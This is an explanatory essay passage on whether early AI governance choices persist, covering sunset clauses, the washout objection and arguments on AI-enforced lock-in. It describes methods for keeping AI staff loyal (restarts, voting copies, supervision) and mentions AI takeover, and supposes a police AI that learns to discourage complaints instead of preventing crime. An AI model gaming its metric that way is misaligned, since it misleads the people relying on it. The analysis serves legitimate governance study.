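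If policies often last because few people care enough to raise the question again, as Freitas-Groff found, then it matters a great deal what happens to a rule when no one acts. A rule with a sunset clause expires, while one with only a review clause stays in force. Sunset clauses also help companies that want to escape a safety duty, because blocking a renewal is usually easier than passing a repeal.

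A review clause seems better for duties to test models and report incidents, where a gap in the rules could be dangerous. An expiry date makes more sense for powers that a government could abuse, such as the power to shut down a company's models. Legislators could also let a rule expire only once its replacement is in force. That avoids a gap, but it lets anyone who benefits from a bad rule preserve it by blocking the replacement.

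## Whether early choices would survive transformative AI

Sunset clauses and regular reviews can correct a bad rule only while people can still change it. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove that ability by letting whoever holds power at the time preserve their institutions for thousands of years or more. An early choice still in force then might last far longer than any law has so far. But the arrival of transformative AI could also undo the early choice.

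### Three claims about the long term

"Long-term" can hide three different claims about an early choice:

- it lasts until transformative AI arrives
- it affects how people handle the transition to transformative AI
- its effects last long after the transition.

The first two claims are true of the imagined 2019 incident-reporting law. Whether the third is true depends on what the dangerous fault would have done if the law hadn't exposed it. If the fault would have caused a disaster from which civilisation never recovered, the law has a permanent effect even if parliament repeals it in 2036. If it would have caused one bad year, the law may make no difference to anyone in 2500.

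The papers of 2018–2020 mostly claimed that early choices would last until advanced AI arrived and would affect how people governed it. Baum expected researchers to keep their habits until then, Cihon wanted standards to be ready, and Dafoe wanted to embed principles early. Their case did not require a law from 2019 to remain in force centuries later. But many of the futurists Baum described cared about AI because it might change the course of civilisation, so they assumed that the outcome of the transition would last. Stix and Maas came closest to explaining why it would, when they mentioned a future government that might use AI to make its own values permanent.

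Greaves and MacAskill argued in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they took to begin perhaps 100 years after a decision. For a choice made in 2019, the far future would begin around 2119, about as far ahead as Freitas-Groff could follow ordinary policies.

### The washing-out objection

Later events tend to erase the effects of earlier ones. If a choice has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its effect through each century, it has a 35 per cent chance of still mattering after 1,000 years and about a 1 in 38,000 chance after 10,000 years. Critics of long-term planning say the effects of present actions "wash out" in this way.

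In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a strong version of the objection, arguing that nobody can be justified in believing that an action available now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years ahead. One of his reasons is that people can't tell which actions would help over such a period, which is the direction condition in its most demanding form. He thinks they can't even justify believing that a nuclear war would do more harm than good over that period. But his argument concerns a billion years, and he still thinks AI risk deserves attention for its effects on the next few generations.

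People who accept the objection often make an exception for human extinction. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper calls survival and extinction "persistent states" because each tends to last once it begins. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* adds that people can steer away from such a state without predicting the far future in detail, since some could begin soon.

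### How advanced AI could make institutions last

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that extinction is not the only event that could predictably affect the long-term future. An AI takeover, for example, would probably leave behind a growing civilisation of AI systems. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future must therefore think that one kind of civilisation would be predictably better than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that comparison but reject one between, say, a future dominated by the United States and one dominated by China.

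He sets three requirements for an effect to answer the objection: it could easily have failed to happen, it should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it should change how good we expect the far future to be. These resemble contingency, persistence and direction, but his persistence requirement is far stricter than the one applied to the 2019 reporting law, which only had to last 16 years.

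MacAskill's main example of a lasting institution is a constitution that an AI enforces. Suppose one government dominates the world after AGI arrives. It trains an AGI to understand its constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, then puts the army and police under that system's control. It stores copies in many places. When a working copy has learned a great deal and may have changed, the government starts up the original to check whether the two still agree. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military AI obeyed the treaty.

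Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The copies would probably do more to keep a ruler in power than a longer life would. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that an end to ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators presumably fall for other reasons, such as coups, which an army of loyal copies would not stage.

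A regime that could design its successors would need less force to stay in power. It could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, so that nobody wanted to rebel. MacAskill points out that values could become fixed even without a dictator. If moral views improve partly because each generation departs from its parents' views, parents who could pass on their own views exactly might unintentionally end that progress.

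There may also be fewer disruptions. New inventions have often upset old regimes, but inventions would become rarer once people had discovered nearly everything useful. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, countries could hold what they had indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks whole star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack.

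Rulers wouldn't need all of this at once. They might first secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. This fall would reduce the typical distance from the average by only about 18 per cent, so most of the uncertainty would remain. MacAskill gives the figure as his own view, without a calculation, and it covers everything that may happen this century. AI governance in 2018–2020 could account for only a small part of the fall.

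### Why timing matters

The objection and the reply differ largely over when institutions might become permanent. The earlier example gave a choice a 90 per cent chance of keeping its effect through each century. That example can be extended to include a chance each century that institutions become permanent.

| Chance each century that institutions become permanent | Chance that the choice still matters when they do |
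|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 82% |

The effects of an early choice will probably fade before outcomes become permanent if that point is far off, but they need to last only a few decades if it comes sooner. MacAskill thinks outcomes may become permanent soon, and cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77 per cent.

He gives less support for the requirement that people can predict whether an effect will be good. His best example is world dictatorship. He argues that it would probably be bad because people who seize that much power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and because a dictator never has to answer critics. But predicting that a world dictatorship would be bad is much easier than predicting which standard or law from 2019 would make one less likely.

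### The argument that lock-in is feasible

MacAskill takes the case for AI-enforced constitutions from Finnveden and colleagues, so the two works are not independent support for it. He also prefers their definition of lock-in, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards.

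The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, so a feature doesn't count as open just because people today know little about it. Finnveden and colleagues rejected a definition based on whether anyone is able to change the feature, because it is hard to say what beings designed to dislike a change are "able" to do. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled views of thoughtful people who would still listen to a new argument.

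On this definition, a rule can lock something in even if the rule itself does not last. For example, a law that prevented extinction would meet the definition even if everyone later forgot the law.

They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. AI could be transformative without reaching that level, though they think less capable systems might be enough for their argument to hold.

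An institution meant to uphold its founders' choices would need an exact record of what they wanted. Writing preserves only part of this, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new moral problem. An AI system that had studied the founders' views in detail could answer such questions, and computers can store the system almost without error. If each copy of a bit of data has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three independent copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in different places also protects against fires and earthquakes, which would destroy neighbouring copies together.

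The institution would also need its staff to keep the same goals. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI staff would do so, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive because the institution could ban faster rivals. Learning might still change the systems' goals, so the institution could restart them often from a trusted version, let several copies vote, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If the systems kept changing their minds because of a philosophical argument, the institution could forbid the argument. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

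Finally, the institution would have to defeat its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could assign an AI system to watch every person. In 2022, renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year to watch one person constantly. They expected the price to fall. The remaining threats would be very rare natural disasters and, eventually, alien civilisations.

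They consider the arguments about memory and defence solid, but are less sure about loyalty because they can't rule out every possible cause of change. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, and accept that perhaps almost nobody would build one whose goal they could never revise.

The argument that early choices would last depends heavily on the assumption that one power becomes dominant. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed the term "decisive economic advantage" to study when an early lead in AGI would become lasting dominance and when it would be only a temporary head start. If leads are temporary, rivals could continue to disrupt one another's institutions, as they have in the past.

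### Which rules would AI preserve?

Even if all of this is possible, an AI-enforced constitution would preserve the rules its founders wrote into it, and a rule from 2019 would be protected only if they included it. A government that set up such a system in 2040 might keep the old duty to report AI failures, or it might drop the duty as obsolete because an AI was already monitoring every laboratory. An expiry date in an earlier law would matter only if the government kept that too.

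MacAskill's closest example from ordinary politics is the US Constitution. He says its founders' liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States leads the development of superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have shaped the far future in a way they would have liked. This suggests that choices about who holds power and how they can lose it are the most likely to carry over. Most AI rules of 2018–2020 dealt with products, research papers and management procedures. The American export control Act of 2018 comes closer to deciding who holds power, because the government has already used it to decide who may use a frontier model.

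The transition could also remove rules that had been durable until then. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A country with strict AI rules might similarly abandon them if a less careful rival pulled ahead.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of superhuman AI could provoke strikes, mass movements or revolts before the technology arrives, and that these could be strong enough to redirect its development. If a government suppressed them, the existing order might become more entrenched, perhaps for decades. Jedlička offers historical comparisons and says that the timing and outcome of such events are hard to predict.

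Upheaval can also spread an early choice. Before the American Civil War, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges. The Union's victory sped up the adoption of Stephenson's gauge, which became the standard. Stephenson's choice survived partly because the side that used it won the war, which nobody could have known when he built his first railways.

### Lasting effects without enforcement

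An early choice could also have permanent effects without any AI to enforce it, most clearly if it prevents or causes a catastrophe. For example, a rule that stops AI systems from helping people design pathogens, or keeps them out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, would have a permanent effect if it prevented even one catastrophe.

Ownership could have lasting effects too. If AI systems did nearly all paid work, most people could not earn wages, and those who already owned the systems could keep most of the income. Competition and tax laws passed before that point would help determine who held power afterwards.

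A society might also come to depend on AI decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime and stop training detectives. If the system learned to discourage complaints rather than prevent crimes, reported crime would fall even as actual crime rose, and few people would know how to investigate crimes without the system. The human oversight requirement in the EU's 2019 guidelines is directly relevant to such cases, but the binding version has not yet taken effect. People could still reverse this kind of dependence, though doing so would get harder each year, so it is a weaker form of lock-in than a constitution with its own army.

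Early choices may persist in AI systems themselves. Jedlička calls early technical and governance choices "foundational imprints" when they leave lasting traces in the behaviour of later models. Developers choose a model's training data and teach it what to refuse, and some of this may pass to its successors. Jedlička cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, which is consistent with China's content rules. Those rules still rely on the 2018 test of "public opinion attributes". If developers trained later models on the answers of earlier ones, the test's effects could outlast the rules.

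This is the most direct route from an ordinary regulation to the values of advanced AI, but there is little evidence yet that imprints last. The Chinese rules are still in force, so the refusals may show only that companies obey current law. Developers can also retrain their models. A better test would be whether new models still follow a rule that a government has repealed.
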